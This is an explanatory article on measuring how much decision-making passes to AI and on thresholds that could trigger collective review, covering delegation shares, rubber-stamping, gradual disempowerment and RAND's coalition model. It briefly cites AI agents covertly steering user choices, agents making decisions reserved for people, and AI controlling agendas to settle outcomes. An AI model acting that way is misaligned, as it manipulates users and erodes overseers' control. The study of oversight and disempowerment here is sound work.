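# Indicators and thresholds that could trigger explicit collective decisions on AI delegation

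## Measuring how much is decided by AI, and what a threshold adds

AI delegation means letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person or body would otherwise make. Examples include software that pays small insurance claims, screening tools that reject job applicants, and software agents that design an AI company's experiments. Most rules for such systems deal with one system or one type of decision at a time, covering matters such as accuracy or the right to appeal. A smaller group of research proposals, company practices and laws addresses the total amount of delegation. The idea is to track what share of all consequential decisions AI makes, and to set in advance a level at which a responsible body must decide whether that share should grow further. Most of these schemes do only part of this. A decision is consequential if it has a material effect on people's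 rights, money, safety or future options, though each scheme defines the boundary differently.

### How a total arises that nobody chose

The argument for watching the total is older than AI. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what he called the tyranny of small decisions, using the example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most people there would have preferred to keep the trains, but trip by trip they took the car, the plane or the bus, and the service ended. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints the passage in which Kahn states the general point. If a hundred consumers each choose x, the market delivers X, which is 100 times x, but those same people would not necessarily have voted for X if asked.

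Odum (1982) applied this idea to ecology in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned the loss, but owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one after another, and nobody with the power to decide whether to keep the marshes was ever asked to do so.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same argument about AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They add that each step makes the next harder to refuse, a point mostly missing from the Ithaca story. A firm that refuses to let AI guide its decisions falls behind firms that do. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. Staff lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Control passes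 to AI through a series of sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money, rather than in a single act.

That is a forecast about whole economies, and the authors argue for it rather than measure it. The mechanism is easier to check on a small scale. An article in the trade publication Chief Talent Officer describes how a hiring tool drifts. At first it summarises résumés. Then it ranks them. Then somebody sets a cutoff, because the recruiters have too many to read, and later somebody connects the cutoff to an automatic rejection email. No one approved the move from summarising to rejecting, since each step was a change to the software's settings. The article also quotes a 2022 survey by SHRM, an association of HR professionals, in which 64% of respondents said that their automation or AI tools filtered out unqualified applicants automatically. (How many of those employers had chosen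 this deliberately, the figure doesn't show.)

This argument can show that nobody chose the total amount of AI delegation, but not that the total is too high, because people who considered it might have been quite happy with it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) worry a good deal about delegation in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, but they grant that AI advice can reach people who cannot afford a professional and can improve decisions that were poor to begin with. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a capable system. The accumulation of delegation is therefore a reason to ask somebody whether the total is acceptable, but it doesn't settle what they should answer.

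Gradual change has no obvious moment for a collective decision. A threshold can create one if an organisation commits in advance to reviewing its use of AI when a chosen measure reaches a set level. Odum hoped instead for officials and scientists with a view of the whole, but he was gloomy about getting them because politics and research funding both reward people for solving small problems. A fixed threshold is less demanding for the people involved, and they commit to it while turning back is still easy.

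### The delegation share

To set such a level, somebody first needs a quantity. The natural candidate is the delegation share, the fraction of a defined set of consequential decisions that AI makes:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i w(i) \times a(i)}{\sum_i w(i)}$$

Here $w(i)$ is the weight given to decision $i$ for its stakes, and $a(i)$ is the AI's part in it, from 0 (a person decided alone) to 1 (the AI decided alone). If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to a plain count.

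A hypothetical insurer handles 10,000 claims a year. AI settles 9,500 of them, worth 200 euros each, and no employee sees them. The other 500 are worth 20,000 euros each. For these, the AI makes a recommendation and an employee signs off, accepting it 97% of the time. The small claims total 1.9 million euros and the large ones 10 million, which makes 11.9 million overall.

| Weight of each claim | What counts as decided by AI | AI share |
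|---|---|---|
| Equal | Claims that no employee sees | 95% |
| Its value in euros | Claims that no employee sees | 16% |
| Its value in euros | Those claims, plus every accepted recommendation | about 97% |

The insurer is the same in every row. A manager who wanted to reassure the board could truthfully report a delegation share of 16%, while a critic could just as truthfully report 97%. This is the main difficulty with any threshold on the delegation share. The insurer could be far above or far below a 50% limit, depending on choices that somebody made before measuring anything.

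One of these four choices is which decisions to count. Chief Talent Officer describes a job with 600 applicants, where the AI removes 450 and the manager interviews eight of the remaining 150 and hires one. If only the hire counts as a decision, the AI share is zero, because a person made it. If each of the 600 verdicts on who goes forward counts, the AI share is at least 75%, because the AI made the 450 rejections. The manager chose freely, but only from the applicants the AI had left in. Political scientists call power over which options reach the decider agenda control, and a count of final decisions leaves it out.

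Another is the weighting. Euros are convenient because the insurer already records them, but a refused claim for 200 euros can hurt a poor household more than a delayed one for 20,000 hurts a company. Weighting each claim separately also misses errors that claims share. If 9,500 employees each decided one claim, their different mistakes would partly cancel out, whereas a flaw in a single model is repeated across all 9,500. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite earlier work on this problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many deciders rely on the same algorithm and society can end up worse off even though each decider becomes more accurate. On that view, the small claims are closer to one very large decision than to 9,500 small ones, and the 16% is too low.

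The measurement period also affects the result. One month of hailstorms brings in thousands of small claims and raises the share by count, though nobody has given the AI any new authority. A yearly average smooths out that spike, but it can also hide a real change that began in November.

The remaining choice, what counts as "made by AI", is the hardest, and it separates the last two rows of the table.

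### Approval that is not a decision

Many arrangements fall between "a person decided" and "the AI decided". The blog post *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* (2025) distinguishes avoidance, supervision (the user reviews the output carefully) and delegation (the user trusts the AI to finish the task alone). Chief Talent Officer has four grades, in which the AI assists, informs, recommends or determines. In principle each grade could have its own value of $a(i)$, say 0.5 for "recommends", but that value would be a guess about what the person did with the recommendation, which varies between employees and probably also with the time of day.

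Rubber-stamping means approving an AI's decisions without really checking them, so that the AI in effect decides. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives several reasons to expect it. People who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely (approval fatigue). They accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). Reviewers also get worse at the job the longer they do it, because the skill to judge fades with disuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) holds that human oversight takes more than a signature and means being actively involved in monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions, and being able to intervene.

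The 97% share in the table is an upper bound because it counts every agreement with the AI as deference. A 97% acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that the insurer's staff are rubber-stamping, since a good AI and competent employees would agree most of the time anyway. Suppose that employees who had not seen the recommendation would reach the same result in 90% of the large claims. Then the recommendation changed the outcome in only about 7% of them, and a share that counts only changed outcomes is 22% by value. With only the acceptance rate to go on, the true share for this insurer could be almost anywhere between 16% and 97%.

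Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose a better measure: how often people follow the AI when its recommendation conflicts with the view they already held, with expert advice, or with an alternative the experimenter has shown them. They define delegation as taking an AI's answer as the basis for a consequential decision, with little checking or comparison, so asking a chatbot for background information doesn't count. They acknowledge that the evidence for delegation in this strong sense is thin, because most studies record what people intend or report rather than what they do.

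A measure of changed outcomes misses the employee who approves a sound AI proposal without opening the file. The outcome is the same as if they had checked, but they would also approve a flawed proposal. Detecting this requires testing the checking itself. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest inserting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the human reviewers override. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds. The method probably overstates how well reviewers normally check, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They also cite a trial in which participants 86% of the time chose the option that their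 AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. To interpret that figure as deference, one would need to know how often people choose the same option when no agent is promoting it.

Because of this difficulty, a company can avoid a penalty tied to the delegation share without delegating less. Suppose the insurer's regulator caps the share by count at 90% and treats every claim with a human signature as a human decision. The insurer can hire a few people to click "approve" on the small claims all day. The measured share would fall from 95% to zero, while the AI would still decide the same claims as before.

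### Indicator, threshold and tripwire

An indicator is a quantity tracked over time as evidence of how much decision-making has passed to AI, such as the delegation share or the number of minutes an employee spends on a large claim. A threshold is a level of an indicator fixed in advance, such as a delegation share of 60% by value. A tripwire is a threshold plus a response that somebody has committed to beforehand, such as a review, an approval or a halt. One example is a rule that once the share reaches 60% by value, no further type of claim goes to the AI until the board has voted. An insurer that only displays the share on a dashboard has an indicator. If it marks a red line on the dashboard, it has a threshold, but nobody has committed to act when the share crosses the line.

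Some thresholds apply to a change rather than a level, so they need a baseline, the past state against which to measure the change. If the baseline moves with the share of decisions made by AI, that share can rise gradually without ever triggering a review, which is the problem the threshold was supposed to solve. Suppose the share starts at 40% and rises by four points a year, and a review is required whenever it is more than five points above the baseline. A baseline fixed at 40% triggers a review in the second year, whereas a baseline reset each year to the previous year's share never triggers one, even though the share reaches 80% after ten years.

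Indicators also differ in whether they change before the harm (leading) or after it (lagging). Pistillo and colleagues give an example of each for AI companies. The leading indicator is the time staff take to review and fix problems flagged by automated monitors, which grows as reviewers become overloaded. The lagging indicator is reports of AI agents making decisions that the company had reserved for people. Leading indicators give false alarms, while lagging ones are more certain but may come too late. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that each step makes reversal harder, a late warning is worse here than a false alarm.

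The same paper rejects one kind of threshold, a proposal that the great powers pause AI development once tests detect a hazardous capability. It argues that without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. A treaty between rival powers is very different from claims handling, but part of the objection applies to any scheme in which the party that does the measuring also profits from staying under the threshold, or in which stopping means losing business to a competitor that has no threshold.

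### One system or the total

Most limits on AI decisions apply to each decision separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, which is to automate a decision if scores such as confidence are high enough and risk is low enough, and otherwise to send it to a person or abstain. This rule doesn't limit the total number of decisions that AI makes. As models improve, more decisions meet the same criteria, and the share delegated to AI rises without any change to the rule. The "influence ceiling" in Chief Talent Officer, a maximum role for AI that an organisation sets for each type of decision, doesn't limit the total either. Nor does the non-delegable core of Engin and colleagues, which concerns the accountability that must surround any decision exercising governing authority. An organisation could respect all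 of these limits and still lose the knowledge it needs to run without AI.

A limit on the total has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't restrict which decisions AI makes. 16% by value may include the one type of claim that people should always have decided. Pistillo and colleagues note a similar problem inside AI companies, where a modest average can hide whole lines of research in which AI leads every task. Measuring the total also requires somebody who can see all the systems at once, which a single department usually can't. That is why Kulveit and co-authors, who propose tracking human influence across whole societies, start from the total, as does a RAND model of which groups could still settle a choice without AI.

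Any scheme can be compared with the others by asking four questions: what it counts, who sets the level, who decides when the number crosses it, and what happens if nobody acts. The insurer example shows how much depends on what is counted. For setting the level, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests that stakeholders could each name a number and adopt something like the median, which limits the influence of outliers and of people who exaggerate for effect. But the paper reports no known work on choosing the measure and the level together, and the table above suggests that the two can't sensibly be chosen separately. The decision after a crossing could belong to the unit that runs the AI, its board, a regulator or a parliament. If nobody acts, either delegation stops until someone approves more of it, or it continues until someone objects. If the insurer's board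 never votes, for example, the first rule leaves new claims with the staff, while the second hands them to the AI, so the total again grows without anyone choosing it.

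## The "gradual disempowerment" proposal to track human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state, and watching for a decline. It argues that even if no AI rebels, people could lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under, perhaps permanently, as companies and governments adopt ordinary improvements in AI because they work. An insurer's board could, at least in principle, look at all the company's AI systems together and vote on them, but a whole society has no body that could do the same.

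### Why people would lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument by asking why governments and markets serve people at all, even imperfectly. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But states also need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies need staff, so neither can neglect people past a certain point. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

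If AI does the same work more cheaply, institutions depend less on people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. Citizens could still vote for laws that protect their jobs, but companies that gain from replacing them could spend money to change those laws and public opinion. Friendlier laws would then bring those companies more money. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore proposes measuring the economy, culture and politics together. A stable figure in one of them wouldn't be very reassuring if pressure was building up in the others.

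The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but disputes parts of their argument. He doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He thinks ordinary people's ability to refuse to work and, in the last resort, to rebel is what protects them. He also points out that dictatorships have needed workers and soldiers too, and that this only stopped them from going too far. The share of government revenue that comes from wages would be a useful early indicator on Kulveit and colleagues' account, but on Mowshowitz's it would be more useful to know how long the power stations and the army could run without their staff.

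### The proposed measures

Some of the proposed measures are close to the delegation share, while others concern human influence more broadly. The table lists the data each would need and possible sources for it.

| Measure | Data needed | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Income from AI, separate from wages and other returns on capital | National accounts, with new questions to companies |
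| Major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | A list of major decisions, with who proposed and who settled each | Board papers and approval logs |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Payments that AI systems made without a person's approval | Banks and card companies, if they marked such payments |
| Share of widely consumed content made primarily by AI | Audience figures and the origin of each popular item | Platforms and publishers |
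| Relationships between people and AI | How many people have them, and how deep they go | Surveys and chat logs |
| Complexity of legislation | The text of the laws | Published statutes |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | The steps that AI carries out in each | Agencies' internal records |
| Whether democratic processes still affect outcomes | What voters want, compared with what governments do | Opinion polls and policy records |

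It is uncertain whether any public body was regularly compiling the economic and political figures in 2026. Narrower counts exist. For example, the EU has a public database of online platforms' moderation decisions, and some AI companies measure how much of their own research AI does.

AI's share of GDP looks like the most conventional indicator on the list, but it tells us about human influence only if people can own an AI system without controlling it, which is contested. National accounts divide most income between labour and capital, and what AI earns goes to capital because somebody owns the software. Kulveit and colleagues would make AI a third category. The economist Tyler Cowen, as Mowshowitz reads him, assumes that owners always control their AI systems, in which case a rising AI share reflects which people are getting rich. Mowshowitz replies that competition will push many owners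 to let their systems run on their own.

AI's measured share of GDP also depends on how its work is priced. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost 1 million euros a year with an AI service that costs 200,000, and its output stays the same. A statistician who counts payments for AI would record 200,000 euros, while one who counts the value of the work that AI now does would record 1 million. If the service then halves in price, the first figure drops to 100,000 euros, although AI does as much as before. Cheap AI could therefore take over a large part of the economy's decisions without payments for it ever making up a large share of GDP.

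The fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI avoids this problem because it counts decisions directly. As a measure of the delegation share, it gives minor decisions no weight. However, the word "primarily" sets a threshold that can distort the result. If AI contributes 45% of every major decision at a company, its average contribution is 45%, but the fraction of decisions made primarily by AI is zero. A small improvement in the software could then raise that fraction from zero to 100%. Companies would also have to do the counting themselves, and a company that wants to impress investors with its use of AI will define "primarily" differently from one that fears a regulator.

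Unsupervised spending may be the easiest of the three economic measures to audit because payments leave records, but supervision is hard to define. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) explains that an AI agent takes a general goal from its user, turns it into a plan and carries out the steps. A manager might approve a monthly budget of 10,000 euros once, and the agent might then make 300 purchases that nobody looks at. All of that money or none of it could count as unsupervised, depending on how supervision is defined. The measure also misses payments by people who pay whatever invoices an AI tells them to pay. Mowshowitz expects many people to end up acting for AI systems in this way.

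The cultural measures cover what people read and watch, whom they form attachments to, and how ideas and habits spread. A count of AI-made content would need a rule for mixed cases, such as a chapter that AI drafts and a novelist rewrites. In politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. Laws are public, so anyone could start measuring this now. But tax law was hard to read long before AI, and a law that handed a whole field of policy to an AI system in one clear sentence would score well.

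Whether voting still affects outcomes is much closer to the concern of "Gradual Disempowerment", but much harder to establish. Measuring this also requires a baseline. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people already have little effective say, so a low reading in 2030 might be no lower than one from 2020 would have been.

### Thresholds and limits

None of these measures has a set level that should trigger action. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the research question of where the thresholds or tipping points lie beyond which human influence is critically weakened. Seventeen months later, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) still treated the question as open in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They ask for a formal definition and suggest looking for gradual disempowerment in data that track the same systems over time.

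A tipping point would be a level past which a society's loss of human influence feeds on itself. Setting a threshold requires knowing roughly where that point lies and leaving enough time to respond before reaching it. For example, a hypothetical tax authority could return to human decisions as long as a third of its original caseworkers were still employed and in practice at deciding cases. If it loses 10 percentage points of them a year, and parliament needs two years to pass a law, the threshold has to be set at 53% or higher. The same calculation for a whole society would require an estimate of its tipping point, and nobody has a good one.

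It may help to measure whether people could take decisions back as well as how many they have given away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency as a value between 0, where people have no meaningful influence, and 1, where their influence is strong. A low value describes the present state only. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge, so dependence on AI needn't be disempowerment at all. A single number of this kind also says nothing about who holds the influence. A value of 0.6 could describe a working democracy or a small group of people with firm control of the machines. (RAND's model of who could still settle a choice without AI deals with this more directly.)

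Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to limit AI's influence, but don't say what level of their metrics should trigger any of them. Governments could tax AI revenue progressively and distribute the money to people. They could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's autonomy in some fields, and limit its ownership of assets and participation in markets. Kulveit and colleagues also want social norms against AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable. They regard these limits mostly as stopgaps, and admit that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment as a whole.

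Mowshowitz asks what anybody would do once the measures showed a problem, and he doubts that any of the proposed limits would work well. He argues that a tax on AI income would encourage people to report that income as their own. Norms bind only people, and he expects them to fail because adopting AI is so profitable. Under mandatory oversight, overseers who can't follow the AI's decisions, and who know that arguing with it slows everyone down, will expect to lose their jobs if they argue. His objections assume AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, so they apply less to a rule that covers, say, benefit claims today. They are still a reason not to postpone the response, because he thinks every one of these limits gets harder to enforce as AI improves.

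### Adoption is not the same as disempowerment

A more basic objection, raised in the post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* on the discussion forum LessWrong, is that many proposals don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they may have lost nothing important and may simply be getting more done, and many people would welcome the increase in AI use.

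This problem affects some of the proposed measures more than others. AI's share of GDP and the share of content made by AI are close to pure measures of adoption. Unsupervised spending is less affected because it at least measures spending that nobody was checking, and whether voting still affects outcomes isn't about adoption at all. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence as a research question, but they don't answer it. Until somebody does, a threshold on an adoption measure would trigger a review of good and bad changes alike. That may be acceptable if the review requires few resources, but it makes the threshold a poor basis for an automatic halt.

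The post contrasts an artist who uses AI to realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which is more like curating. Adoption figures would count both as artists who use AI. One remedy in the post is to add other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. An interviewer could ask an illustrator whether the finished picture was the one they had in mind.

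People can also report whether they feel disempowered, but there is evidence that their answer depends on when they are asked. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. They counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions didn't fit their values. In some conversations, the AI wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. In others, users treated the AI as an authority over them. The potential for severe disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

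That is rare, but it could still affect many people. The study cites 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If each had one conversation a week and one in a thousand went this way, that would be 800,000 conversations a week. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, the potential for disempowerment also became more common over time, for reasons the study could not determine. According to Anthropic, users tended to rate these exchanges favourably at the time but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the advice. A satisfaction score at the end of each chat would therefore have been misleading, and interviewing users some weeks later might work better.

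The study shows that disempowerment can be measured separately from AI use, at least for individuals. It doesn't cover the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about. A country's people could have very few disempowering conversations with AI while its government let AI run the ministries.

### Formal measures of empowerment

The post also suggests using mathematical definitions of empowerment. An influential one, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, asks how much a person's actions make a difference to what happens next:

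$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the person's action, $S'$ is the state of the world afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, or how much one could learn about the action from the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among their actions, $p(a)$. Someone with four buttons that reliably produce four different results has 2 bits of empowerment, because two yes-or-no questions about the result are enough to identify the button. If an AI system intervenes so that every button produces the same result, the person has zero bits.

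This definition counts different results whether or not the person wants any of them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts instead from power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. The post links to a related measure, POWER, which roughly averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. Measures of this type handle knowledge poorly. In the post's example, someone who receives a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons isn't particularly empowered, yet a formula that assumes they will always press the best button rates them as nearly all-powerful. *A Fair Objective* also leaves out people's ability to affect what *other* people can attain, which makes up much of politics.

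A third definition deals with the coding example more directly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares a person who takes advice from an AI with the same person acting alone. In simplified form:

$$\text{Dis} = V_{\text{alone}} - V_{\text{with AI}}$$

Both values measure how well outcomes meet the person's original goals. A programmer who would have reached 60 alone and reaches 75 with AI has an index of −15, so the AI has empowered them. If they reach 45 with AI instead, the index is +15. The baseline is fixed at the start, so it doesn't fall as the person's skills fade.

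Outside a model, though, somebody has to estimate what the programmer would have achieved without AI, and the estimate becomes guesswork once everyone in the trade has used AI for years. The paper also excludes cases in which the AI changes what the person wants. Adding up individual scores could also miss the problem. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, every user might get a healthy negative index every year while people as a group lose influence over the institutions around them.

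### Planting errors for reviewers to find

To detect rubber-stamping, the post recommends planting cases that a reviewer ought to flag, as Pistillo and colleagues do for AI companies. This is the most practical of the remedies. Two insurers might each handle 500 large claims a year, with staff accepting 97% of the AI's recommendations and overturning 15. At the first, the AI makes 15 mistakes and staff catch them all. At the second, it makes 50 and staff catch 15, so they approve 35 bad decisions even though the acceptance rate is the same. If each insurer plants 40 flawed claims that are about as hard to spot as the real mistakes, the first team should flag nearly all of them and the second about 12. The result is rough, since 12 out of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 18% to 45%. An insurer that had promised to halt below 40% would need a larger test to be confident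 that its detection rate was below that threshold.

The timing of the test also matters. The researcher Nicolas Spatola describes his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). Systems that gave people direct answers, rather than helping them deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not a specific figure for regulators to use in a rule. If the direction is right, a team that passes in its first month may fail a year later. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can detect failures after repeated exposure to the system.

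He also warns against expecting much from explanations of the AI's output. Citing an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he writes that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the reviewer has a reason to make the effort.

Planted errors become less informative as AI gets better than its reviewers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can weaken oversight because reviewers get less practice. It cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score roughly 65% and the leading model in 2026 about 94%. Exam questions differ from claims files, but they illustrate a problem for test designers, who have to plant mistakes that a competent reviewer could recognise. A reviewer who finds them all has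 shown that they read the file, but may still miss the subtler mistakes a stronger AI would make.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post raises a different problem. Planted cases concentrate on failures that are easy to anticipate and set up, and they ignore the institution's own reasons for not acting. If a reviewer correctly spots a fault, the organisation may respond slowly, or not at all because it fears that responding would expose it to liability, and it could still pass every test of its reviewers. To catch this, the test would have to continue after the reviewer flags the case and record how long someone with the authority to act takes to correct the decision or switch the system off.

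## RAND's model of who can still decide without AI

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US policy research organisation, try to measure directly whether people could still overrule AI. Figures on how much people use AI don't show this. The model tracks which groups have enough power to settle a choice, and how many people and AI systems belong to those groups. The RAND metrics are meant to work for many kinds of decision-making body, from a company board to a parliament, whereas the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose differ for the economy, culture and politics.

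### Decisive and minimal coalitions

The model draws on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' votes or preferences into a collective decision. A rule for doing this is called an aggregation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives examples including majority rule, weighted majority rule (some votes count for more) and dictatorship (the result always follows one particular person's vote).

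A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice whatever the others want. The concept comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, and *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* gives the formal version. A coalition $C$ is decisive if, for any two options $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{everyone in } C \text{ prefers } x \text{ to } y \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the group ranks } x \text{ above } y$$

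A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that stops being decisive if any member leaves. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any group of three or more is decisive. That makes 16 decisive coalitions, but only the 10 groups of three are minimal. The distinction matters when one of the members is an AI system. A coalition of four people and an AI is decisive, but this doesn't show that the AI has any power, because three of the people could have decided without it.

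### What happens as AI replaces the members

Suppose the five-member committee approves a city's building projects, and the city replaces its human members one by one with AI systems that have a full vote. (The example is hypothetical and isn't Moon and Boudreaux's.)

| AI members | Human share of votes | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | People who must agree to decide without AI |
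|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 | Not possible |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 6 | 4 | Not possible |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 | Not possible |

Each replacement lowers the human share by the same 20 points, but the third has a much larger effect on who can decide. Before it, three people who agree can approve or reject any project. After it, only the three AI members have enough votes to do that on their own. A steady rise in AI's share can therefore produce an abrupt loss of human power. If the city had promised a review once AI held more than 50% of the votes, the review would start only when the AI members could already outvote any proposal to remove them.

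AI can gain influence earlier than this, though. Suppose the human members vote independently and are equally likely to go either way. A single AI member will be on the winning side 69% of the time, like any other member. Two AI members that always vote together will win 88% of the time, because they need only one of the three people to join them. Three will always win. So AI's influence over disputed choices grows fairly evenly, but people's ability to win when they all agree disappears suddenly.

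The share of coalitions that are all human can also be misleading in a large body. In a parliament of 101 members, 10 of them AI, the 91 human members can pass anything if 51 of them (56%) agree, even though only about one in 1,900 minimal coalitions is all human. The last column of the table is probably a better basis for a threshold, because it shows how united people would have to be to decide without AI.

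### Three metrics and three pathways

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions, and their composition. They also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency, and no single metric detects all three.

Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people have decision-making roles. If the city cuts its committee from five people to three, and then to one official who signs whatever the software produces, the minimal coalition shrinks from three members to two and then one, all of them human. AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves, as in the table. The minimal coalitions there always have three members, and only their composition changes.

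The distribution matters when the same people gain power over different subjects. A city might have separate committees for building, schools and policing. If the same three officials took over all of them, each committee could still have all-human minimal coalitions of the same size as before, but far fewer people could decide anything.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead measures each person's power separately and combines the results. The total gives so much weight to the least powerful that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it. A city run by a single human official would score badly, even though its decision-making would be entirely human in composition.

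### Agenda control

The remaining pathway is agenda control, through which AI can determine the outcome without having a vote, as when the hiring tool removed 450 applicants before the manager saw the list. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

Suppose the city's committee consists of five people again, and they have to choose one of three sites for a hospital. Two members prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to A to B. In a straight vote between two sites, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. (The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.) An AI system that picks two sites for the committee to consider has in effect picked the winner:

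| Site the AI leaves out | Site the committee chooses |
|---|---|
| C | A |
| A | B |
| B | C |

The members vote freely, and all 10 minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, so counting votes would suggest that the AI has no power. Yet the AI can steer the outcome without hiding a site, just by setting the order of the votes. If the committee votes first between A and B, and then between the winner and C, it will choose C. The AI has less influence when people agree. If three members rank A first, A wins every vote it is in, and the AI can defeat it only by leaving it out.

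A better voting rule cannot easily remove this vulnerability. Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy five plausible conditions at once, including that there is no dictator. Majority votes between pairs of options fail because they can produce cycles like the one above. Most other familiar methods fail a different condition, that the group's choice between two options should depend only on how members rank those two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that failure leaves them potentially open to strategic agenda setting.

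An analyst could try to correct the count by treating the AI that draws up the shortlist as part of the committee. If the committee can't choose a site that the AI has left out, no three people can guarantee any site without the AI's help, and the number of all-human minimal coalitions drops from 10 to zero. If the AI can put forward a single site and the committee has to accept it, the AI is decisive on its own. If any three members can add a site to the list, the number returns to 10, but they can't use that power in practice if they don't know which sites are missing. The same committee can look fully human or fully dependent on AI, depending on whether the analyst counts the AI as part of it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend counting the people in decisive coalitions and also testing whether AI shapes the available options.

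Committee chairs and civil servants have always controlled agendas by drawing up shortlists, and Spatola found in his experiments that human expertise still influences people's decisions more strongly than algorithmic expertise does. But a civil servant usually prepares options for a few committees, while a single AI model could do so for thousands and leave out the same kind of option every time.

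### Override rates and borrowed opinions

Most organisations don't decide by formal vote, so Boudreaux also suggests watching simpler trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many.

A falling override rate is as ambiguous as the insurer's 97% acceptance rate, but the time staff spend on each case helps explain it. Suppose staff used to override 8% of recommendations and now override 2%. If they still spend 12 minutes on each case, the AI may have improved. If they now spend one minute, they have probably stopped checking. The scope of the AI's authority also matters, since a constant 5% override rate would be less reassuring if the AI had moved from parking fines to child custody.

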